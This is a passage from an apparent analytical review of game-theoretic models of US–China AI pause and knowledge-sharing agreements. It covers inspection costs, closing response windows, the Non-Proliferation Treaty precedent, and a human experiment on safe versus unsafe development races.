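A simplified case with constant research speed shows why this matters. Call the gap 100 points. A follower that has been keeping pace six months behind must be gaining about 16.7 points a month. Suppose 13.3 of these come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. If the leader stops, six more months at that speed would be enough to draw level. But by the time the gap is down to 50 points, diffusion supplies only 6.6 points a month. The follower closes the first half of the gap in about four months and needs about eight for the second half, so the whole catch-up takes 12 months. In general, it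 takes

(1/δ) × ln(1 + u) months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. The more a follower depends on the leader's discoveries, the longer it takes to catch a leader that has stopped making them.

In Gan's full version, the follower's own research speeds up as its models improve and its compute grows. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculates both percentages from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured either percentage. In the simplified version, with the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

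### Monitoring that deters and that both sides will pay for

Gan then asks whether the two governments would accept an agreement and keep it. Each can pause or secretly advance, with these payoffs (the leader's comes first):

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from assumptions about what each country values and how likely a catastrophe is. Surviving is worth 1 to a country, and controlling the outcome is worth another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, they share control equally and each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one breaks out by advancing while the other pauses, it gets full control and a payoff of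 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both advance, they again share control equally and each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance. Gan adds inspectors. Their effort, m, is the average number of times a month that they would discover a breakout in progress. Each government pays 27 × m in advance for the inspections. If the inspectors discover the breakout within the response window, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race. If they discover it later or never, the cheater gets 3.2. The threat to restart is credible because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

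The monitoring has to be strong enough to deter. If inspectors catch a breakout in time with probability p, the cheater can expect 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p). This is no more than the 2.5 from complying when

p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

Discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 32%, mw has to be 0.383. With a 12-month window, m is therefore about 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, far longer than the window, yet the agreement would still hold.

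Each government must also prefer the agreement to a race. Cooperation raises a government's payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, and each discovery a month lowers it by 27, so a government will accept at most 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056 discoveries a month. At the start of the pause it needs only 0.032, which lowers its payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, so both governments would sign. To meet both conditions, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

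These figures weaken part of Aschenbrenner's objection. Inspectors can deter a breakout without being nearly certain of catching it, because a government that tries and fails ends up much worse off than if it had complied. But if inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a breakout, it still has a 68% chance of succeeding. Even if each government spent the most it was willing to, inspectors would catch only 49% of breakouts in time. Holding the chance of a successful breakout to 5% would take about 0.25 discoveries a month and cost 6.7, far more than the agreement is worth.

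Monitoring at these levels protects a country only if its rival weighs the decision as Gan assumes. A rival that was more reckless, or that valued control more than its opponent realised, might break out anyway and would probably succeed. Gan assumes that governments care only about their average payoff, but a more cautious government might well refuse to rely on such odds.

### Why the window closes during a pause

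Gan's agreement stops capability research but lets both countries keep building data centres. In his model, research speed rises only with the square root of compute, so compute that doubles every six months doubles the follower's potential research speed every year. Both countries' capabilities stay frozen during the pause, but if the follower breaks out at month 12, its research starts at twice the speed it would have had at the beginning of the pause. If it breaks out at month 24, its research starts at four times that initial speed.

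Catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. It doesn't fall to a quarter because diffusion, which does much of the early work, gets no faster. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to find breakouts more quickly, and the monitoring bill rises:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
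|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each government with less than the 1.0 it could expect from a race. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would agree to pay for them.

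Throughout this time, the capability gap between the two countries stays the same. A government that watched only its rival's models would see no change until the agreement was no longer worth keeping. A fixed standard for inspectors can also become useless without anyone noticing. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find any breach within a year, which is just adequate on the first day. If the follower breaks the treaty at month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower caught up with the leader more than a month before they found out.

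Several changes to the terms move the date:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting research takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |

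A one-month delay in restarting after a pause ends the agreement about four months sooner. The delay shortens the time to respond by a month at every date, and near the end of the agreement that time is shrinking by only about a quarter of a month per month. A government that kept its research teams and training plans ready during a pause would therefore help the agreement last, although its rival might find those preparations alarming.

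Matched safety research, by contrast, leaves the response window unchanged. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement requires both countries to do as much safety research as the leader, the simulated chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game. Complying is then worth 2.6, so each country is less tempted to break out, and inspectors need to catch only 27% of breakouts. Each government is also willing to pay a little more to keep the agreement. Together these changes reduce the window needed from 6.9 to 5.4 months. Inspectors would have to check the safety work too, but the agreement would still last longer than in the baseline unless the extra checks raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

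When monitoring costs half as much, the limit at month 31.8 is of a different kind, set by the scheduled end of the pause. The proposed pause lasts 36 months, so only 4.2 months remain by then, less than the follower needs to catch up. The leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

### A tight race leaves less time

Aschenbrenner made his claim about a tight race, and Gan's baseline isn't very tight. The follower does so little research of its own that it would need only 1.7% of the leader's compute to do it. A follower that relies less on diffusion and more on its own research catches up sooner, and its catch-up time shrinks faster. If diffusion supplies 61% of its initial progress instead of 81%, the agreement is possible only until month 8. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring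 it takes about 2.7 times the baseline amount of monitoring, which neither government would pay for even on the first day.

When rivals are exactly equal, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If merely being ahead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement is never possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. If it takes 12 months, the agreement is possible until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

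These results support Aschenbrenner's main point, that near-equal rivals have little time to respond to a breakout, but not his conclusion that any agreement between them must be unstable. The cost of monitoring matters most for such rivals. If monitoring cost half as much, the window needed would fall to about 3.4 months. An agreement with the follower that has as much compute as the leader could then begin, and by Gan's formula, one between equals for whom six months are decisive could last about 11 months.

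His preferred alternative, a healthy lead, also gives more time to respond in Gan's model. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and there is no diffusion, a lag of at least 11.6 months would make an agreement possible at the baseline cost. A lead and an agreement can therefore support each other, though a government with a long lead may see less reason to share control.

The dates also depend on the risk that the leader breaks out. In Gan's baseline, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. But the leader's compute also grows during the pause. If the leader needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to win, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

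### What the dates depend on

The window closes because compute grows, but when the agreement ends depends on numbers that Gan chose. He acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gave to survival and control. Raising the value of control from 4 to 10 makes a breakout more tempting, so the window needed rises from 6.9 to 8.7 months and the agreement ends just before month 12. Unexpectedly, raising the value to 40 reduces the window needed to 4.2 months, and the agreement lasts beyond month 24.

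Higher stakes don't always favour breakout, contrary to Aschenbrenner's assumption. Each government can expect half of the control if it cooperates and survives, so when control is worth more, avoiding a catastrophe is worth more too, and the governments will pay for more inspectors. This argument holds only if inspection costs the same whatever the stakes. Gan's cost covers resources but not the danger that inspectors might expose military secrets, which could easily grow as AI becomes more important.

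The assumed risks of catastrophe matter even more. The game's risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are lower than the 80% risk from a race in Gan's simulation. The simulation takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them only "for the sake of example".

With the 80% figure in the game, an open race is worth 0.2 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = −0.2. A country that waits loses 0.2 by pausing but still has some chance of surviving, so it does better than −0.2. It would therefore rather let the follower's breakout succeed than respond. Because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter it. The threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. An agreement would be possible for the roughly four months between those two points.

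A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't make the agreement last longer. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a government would be willing to answer a breakout by racing from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less to it. The agreement is then possible only until month 0.1 at the baseline cost of monitoring, and until month 5.3 at half that cost. The result of month 18.9 therefore depends on risks that suit an agreement rather well, high enough that both sides want to avoid a race but low enough that each would still start one in response. Doubling the length of the takeoff from 18 to 36 months, with the game's payoffs unchanged, moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

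Gan's dates for the end are also the latest possible in two respects. He assumes that governments don't discount the future and that a catastrophe can happen only once the contest is over. With discounting or an earlier catastrophe, being discovered late would hurt a cheater less, so deterring cheating would take more monitoring and the end would come sooner.

By contrast, his definition of a successful breakout may be too generous to the follower, which wins as soon as it passes the leader's frozen position. In one simulation, the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits for the full 36 months. The follower passes the leader, but then has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, at month 39.6. Breaking out helps such a follower only if it can do something decisive with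 a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres. If Aschenbrenner is wrong about the power of a few months' lead, this follower would gain little from cheating and the agreement would be much safer than the dates suggest.

### Compute that nobody chooses, and agreements that nobody renews

Gan's whole result depends on the fixed growth of compute, which is also the assumption that an agreement could most directly change. If the two countries stopped adding compute as well as pausing research, a breakout at month 24 would take as long as one on the first day. The window would stay open as long as the payoffs stayed the same. But the countries would give up the income from new data centres, which they can still use to serve customers under Gan's pause.

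Even without a limit, compute may grow more slowly than Gan's assumed rate of doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time it takes to build. Epoch AI measures that stock in dollars, and newer chips do more work per dollar, so computing power has probably grown faster. If installed compute did grow only 2.2-fold a year, the follower's potential research speed would rise by about 48% a year instead of doubling, and the window would close much more slowly.

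But governments choose how much to build, and a pause could lead them to build more. A government that expects the agreement to end will want as much compute as possible on the day it does. Extra compute would also shorten its catch-up time, which would strengthen its position during the pause. If both countries reasoned this way, they would cause the early end they were preparing for. Gan does not model this choice, which the two-country compute example was built to study.

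He also does not solve the case where the governments meet repeatedly to renew the agreement. He takes one review date at a time and assumes that cooperation is worth 2.5 at each. Renewal could help, as he expects, because a government with many rounds of cooperation ahead has more to lose. But his game already counts part of that loss, since a breakout that inspectors discover in time leads to an irreversible race.

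The harm from a foreseeable end could outweigh the benefit of renewal. If both governments know that the agreement will lapse at month 18.9, complying at month 12 secures only a few more months of the pause and is probably worth less than 2.5. Breaking out at month 12 then becomes more tempting, and the agreement may fail then too. The same reasoning applies to the month before, as in the repeated game with a known last period.

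Scheduling the restart early enough might avoid this. Suppose the pause lasts 25 months instead of 36. On Gan's baseline numbers, monitoring can deter a breakout until month 18.9. At that point, just over six months of the pause remain, but the follower needs almost seven to catch up, and the time remaining shrinks faster than the catch-up time. The leader would therefore resume work before any breakout could succeed. This assumes that a shorter pause leaves the payoffs unchanged, though it would leave less time for safety research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's baseline numbers, a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on compute itself.

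## Agreements between a leader and a laggard

The agreements discussed so far mostly require similar restraint from both sides. When one side is ahead, the two could instead agree that the laggard stays out of the race and the leader compensates it. A laggard far behind would probably lose any race it resumed, so it has little to threaten the leader with if the compensation stops. It is hard to persuade a laggard to stay out when it is close behind, because it might win.

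*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes compensating the laggard with knowledge. The draft's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs.

### Restraint in exchange for knowledge

In their model, two states accumulate basic AI knowledge, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can pay a cost of 1 to do research, which yields a discovery with probability ν. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states.

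Each period, a discovery is worth α/2 to each state if both have it, and α to the leader if only the leader has it. Each new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being "transformative AI", a milestone that ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period and the loser loses κ. Neither state knows how far away the milestone is.

If the states ignore past behaviour, they race, although a laggard may drop out once it is far enough behind. If their strategies can depend on the past, they can make the following bargain:

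1. The laggard does no research.
2. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same.
3. The leader keeps the final discovery, the one that reaches the milestone.
4. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both return to racing for good.

The leader is then certain to reach the milestone first. The laggard receives knowledge that the leader has already tested, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

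Stafford and Trager compute an example with a discount factor of 0.95, ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. Each state that does research causes both states an expected loss of 0.25 per period from accidents. Solving the model with these numbers gives the payoffs below, which exclude the value of existing knowledge. The leader's payoffs are for the moment after a discovery, when it decides whether to share.

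| Gap in discoveries | Laggard stays out | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

The bargain holds only when the gap between leader and laggard is two. If the gap is one, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discovery to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

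The gap at which the bargain holds depends on the stakes. If the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would stay out at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race and never shares. With a loss of 2, the bargain holds at a gap of one, and with a loss of 10, it holds at gaps of three and four. Higher stakes can make a bargain possible because they make the leader more afraid of losing. But they also make the laggard more eager to win, so it has to be further behind before it will give up.

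The Goldilocks effect arises when a laggard would do research however far behind it was. In the example, a discovery is worth 0.45 per period to a distant laggard, or 8.55 over the whole future. With a 40% chance of a discovery, a period of research is worth 3.4 and costs 1.25, including accidents. If α were below about 0.33, a laggard far enough behind would stop without any bargain, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. A large gap can also prevent a race at somewhat higher values of α if accidents do so much harm that the leader will share just to prevent the laggard's experiments. If α is high enough, no gap prevents a race.

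### Why payments unravel

The leader could offer money instead. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take it and then race. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the laggard falls further behind while it does no research and receives no knowledge.

Suppose the laggard would give up racing once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader would then stop paying at ten, since it would have nothing left to prevent. A laggard nine behind can foresee this, so it resumes the race while it still has a chance. The leader therefore has no reason to pay at nine, which gives the laggard a reason to resume at eight, and so on back to the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this sequence because the gap never grows, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays as strong as it was at the start.

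Agreements based on payments do not always unravel. If discoveries are rare, even a laggard close to the cutoff can expect many more payments, and may prefer them to a race. Stafford and Trager find cases where both payments and sharing work, and others where only payments do. Sharing works better when basic discoveries come quickly but the milestone is probably a long way off.

Keeping the knowledge gap constant may not be enough to preserve the threat in a race for compute. In the model, a laggard that has done no research for years can resume at full speed. A real laggard might have lost its researchers by then, while the leader kept building data centres. The two sides would probably have to limit the leader's compute or let the laggard keep building its own, though that extra compute would make secret research easier.

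The laggard could also use shared knowledge to build weapons, a risk to the leader that the model leaves out. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) studies transfers of technology that has both civilian and military uses, in a model where countries divide their resources between arms and consumption.

### What each side can hide

Stafford and Trager test whether the bargain holds under two kinds of cheating. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It keeps receiving the leader's older discoveries, so it never falls further behind, and it may reach the milestone first. But it pays for the research, cannot openly use what it finds, and reveals its cheating if it causes an accident. The bargain still holds for some parameter values, for instance when the milestone is probably many periods away or accidents are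 likely or damaging.

In another version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it cannot tell when the leader is supposed to share one. The leader instead agrees to share one discovery at fixed intervals. If a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the agreement collapses, because the laggard cannot distinguish bad luck from cheating. The states will still agree to this arrangement if discoveries are moderately likely and moderately valuable, and each has only a small chance of being the milestone.

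These results show that a bargain can work when one side cannot monitor the other at all. They don't cover the case where both sides can hide their work, which is more likely between great powers. Stafford and Trager expect large-scale cheating to be visible through hiring and equipment purchases, and think the chance to cheat a little might make a laggard more willing to sign.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

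Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without the bomb. Many of those countries objected that the superpowers would keep their own bombs and offer nothing in return. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could develop nuclear weapons within ten years.

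The superpowers revised the 1967 draft. The version that the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy. About 40 countries are now capable of developing nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here. The superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to a bomb, and most of the others signed because they were not too close and wanted help with nuclear energy. They acknowledge that security guarantees also mattered. They also report an objection from the historian Dane Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and was willing to share technology with some countries outside it.

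A more serious objection is that civilian nuclear help may have spread the ability to build weapons. Studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow suggest that countries receiving such help were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. According to Rebecca Davis Gibbons, after India's nuclear explosion in 1974 most major suppliers made help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some countries to sign. Help tied to a promise and inspections may therefore have had a different effect from help given without these conditions.

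The objection also shows how the treaty differs from the model. In the model, the leader moves forward as it shares, so the laggard gets no closer to overtaking it. The superpowers already had the bomb, so any useful help with nuclear technology could bring another country closer to that fixed milestone. Stafford and Trager regard this difference as a simplification that leaves the strategic problem much the same, but a fixed milestone makes sharing riskier for the leader.

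The treaty also has many members, and Kaplow argues in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022) that each is willing to comply only as long as the others do. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expects that if more countries pursue nuclear arsenals, a good number of others will follow, according to The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*. A two-player model cannot represent a collapse that spreads from one member to the next.

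According to research by Ding, the United States shared complex nuclear safety and security technologies with its rival Russia from 1994 to 2007, but withheld such technologies from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003.

### When the laggard takes the greater risks

If a bargain fails, the size of the gap also affects how dangerous the race is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how to use a powerful technology. At any time, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. Deployment can win the race, cause a disaster for both, or achieve nothing. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e measures the enmity between the states.

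Suppose the laggard's best version has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it tries. If it would otherwise certainly lose, an attempt gains it e with probability 0.03 and costs it 1 − e with probability 0.11. The attempt is worthwhile if

0.03 × e > 0.11 × (1 − e),

which is true when e is above about 0.79. A bitter enough laggard will therefore gamble even though a disaster is almost four times as likely as a win.

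If the laggard catches up, it understands the same capability better. In one of the paper's parameter settings, an attempt then has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. With enmity at e = 0.9, the model gives a 41% chance that the race ends in disaster when one state is behind, and a 7% chance when they are level. With e = 0.5, the laggard waits, and the chance is about 7% in either case. In general, Stafford and colleagues find that a gap is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, but a tie can be more dangerous when either condition fails.

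Sharing safety knowledge can make disaster more likely in this model. In an example with low enmity (e = 0.3), both states always deploy their most capable version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. If the risk is a little above 20%, they hold back. Safety research that reduced that risk from 22% to 16% would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. A large enough improvement would make the race safer. When enmity is high, the states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, so safety research is more likely to help.

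A leader that shared safety findings without asking for restraint might encourage the laggard to deploy sooner. This danger is smaller in the bargain from *The IAEA Solution*, because the laggard has given up the dangerous line of research.

### Whether rivals should know the gap

A bargain that depends on the size of the gap requires the two sides to have some idea of what it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask whether such knowledge makes a race safer when there is no agreement. Each state in their model starts with a random level of capability and decides how much of it to sacrifice for safety. What remains is its performance, and the chance of winning is

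1/(1 + e^(−m × lead in performance)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 99% if m = 50.

States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but they cut back on safety when they learn that they are close, because giving up a little safety could win the race. In an example where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44 and losing is almost as bad as a disaster, public knowledge of both capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. If the better performer is certain to win, a leader only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster, while a leader at least 0.9 ahead takes no risk.

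Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By contrast, after the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States knew it was close behind and sped up its own satellite programme.

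They also cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case where everyone could see that the gap was too wide for a race to be worthwhile. *The IAEA Solution* credits the same treaty partly to countries that were close to a bomb. Trager co-wrote both papers, and the two explanations may each be right about different members. But because the treaty can illustrate either a wide gap or a narrow one, it is weak evidence about which gaps make agreements work.

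The two models of races without agreements differ on how dangerous it is for rivals to be level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that catches up can achieve the same performance at less risk, and its chance of success does not depend on being slightly ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states do not have the option of waiting to learn more, and when m is high a slight lead decides the race. Level rivals are therefore much more dangerous if a few months' lead in AI would be decisive. In both models, a laggard that knows it has little chance of winning tends to take fewer risks, and greater enmity never makes the race safer.

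Higher stakes can still help sustain an agreement, as the sharing bargain shows, because they give the leader more reason to avoid a race. Inspections also have mixed effects when a small lead is decisive. They help close rivals enforce an agreement, but if it collapses, each side will know exactly how little safety it needs to give up to get ahead.

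## How people and language models play experimental races

A self-enforcing agreement depends on each side reacting to what the other has done. Nobody can run experiments on governments to see whether they do, so two overlapping groups of researchers tested ordinary people, and then large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots). The participants played companies in a short race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. The groups published their results in the summer of 2026.

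### The evolutionary models behind the game

Both experiments build on a race that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) designed in *To regulate or not*. Two developers compete to finish a fixed number of development steps. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s. Both earn a little from the market in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. But a developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that skips them half the time runs half that risk.

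In this model, 100 developers play one another, and each tends to imitate those that earn more rather than look for an equilibrium. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are "conditionally safe", meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move (game theorists call this tit-for-tat).

Suppose the prize, B, is so large that nothing else matters. Two safe developers get B/2 each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish s times as fast, so over the same time each can expect (1 − p) × s × B/2. Both are therefore better off being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. When an unsafe developer meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p) × s × B, and the safe one gets nothing. Imitation favours safety only if safe developers earn more against an even mix of opponents, which requires

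B/2 > (1 − p) × (s × B + s × B/2), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two cutoffs are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. Below 0.33, they earn more by being unsafe, though this counts only their own earnings.

Conditional safety does not change these cutoffs, because a developer that starts copying in the second round is already behind, and in a short race the prize makes up nearly all of the payoff. Copying helps more when the prize is so distant that earnings from each round matter most, and when outsiders seldom catch unsafe developers. Han and colleagues also find that with more competitors, imitation works against safety across a wider range of risks, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer.

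Later models from the same group made little use of the conditional strategy. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) reports that adding the strategy doesn't improve safety. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues left it out of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which shows that unsafe play is rarer if a few developers have many more connections than the rest. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) relies instead on safety pledges and sanctions for players who break them.

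### A race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. If the rival chose Safe, a player earned 1 point for Safe and 2.4 for Unsafe. If the rival chose Unsafe, the player earned 0.6 for Safe and 2 for Unsafe.

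The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which took away everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After every round, both players saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

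Two players who always choose Safe each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. A player who always chooses Unsafe can expect (1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) against an always-Safe player, where p is now the maximum risk, and the always-Safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Two always-Unsafe players can each expect (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2).

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
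|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), which holds when the maximum risk p is about 0.515 or higher. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, which holds when p is about 0.921 or lower. Between these values the game is a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma with p between about 0.13 and 0.515, but none of the three groups played in that range. When p is 0.1, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

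Always Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups once players can start Unsafe and then copy their rival. Against a player who is always Safe, this strategy chooses Unsafe once and wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 0.9, it carries only a 10% chance of a setback and has an expected payoff of about 99.

When Fernández Domingos and Han add the two copying strategies, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe, conditional safety becomes the only equilibrium at 0.9. At 0.1 and 0.6, the only equilibria are always Unsafe and copying after an Unsafe start. Conditional safety succeeds at 0.9 partly because a copier facing a rival who is always Unsafe stays half a step behind, so it loses the race and never faces a setback. It collects 16.6 points, while a player who is Unsafe from the start collects 6.8. Losing would not protect the copier in a race where a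 disaster could strike both sides.

### What the players reacted to

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time at a maximum risk of 0.1, 55.8% at 0.6 and 56.4% at 0.9. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 0.9 than at 0.6, but they did not. Players chose Unsafe this often at 0.9 even though two players who stayed Safe would have earned almost nine times as much as two who stayed Unsafe. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

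The higher figure at 0.1 is weak evidence that people respond to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 0.1 group later, and more than two-thirds of its members came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 0.6 group. The difference between the two groups' figures is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and for paired players' influence on each other.

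For enforcement, it matters more whether players responded to the gap between them or to the rival's last move. A Markov strategy could use the gap, but only a history-dependent strategy would also use the last move. In the fullest statistical model, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time does so about 65% of the time if the rival has just chosen Unsafe, and about 57% of the time if the player is instead a whole step behind, a gap that takes at least two rounds to open.

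Despite the paper's title, the evidence on falling behind is the weaker of the two. The 57% applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and the underlying estimate is barely statistically significant. In simpler models, which assume that the effect of position doesn't depend on what the two players did in the last round, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose Unsafe. But a real effect could be hard to detect, because people who tend to choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

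The evidence that players react to their rival's last move is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this reaction only after their original predictions had failed. The analysis they had planned in advance allows some pairs to be more inclined to play Unsafe than others, and in that analysis the estimated effect falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance. This allowance may also remove some of the effect of copying, since players who copy each other become alike. An Unsafe reply need not be a punishment either, because Unsafe earns more in every round whatever the rival does.

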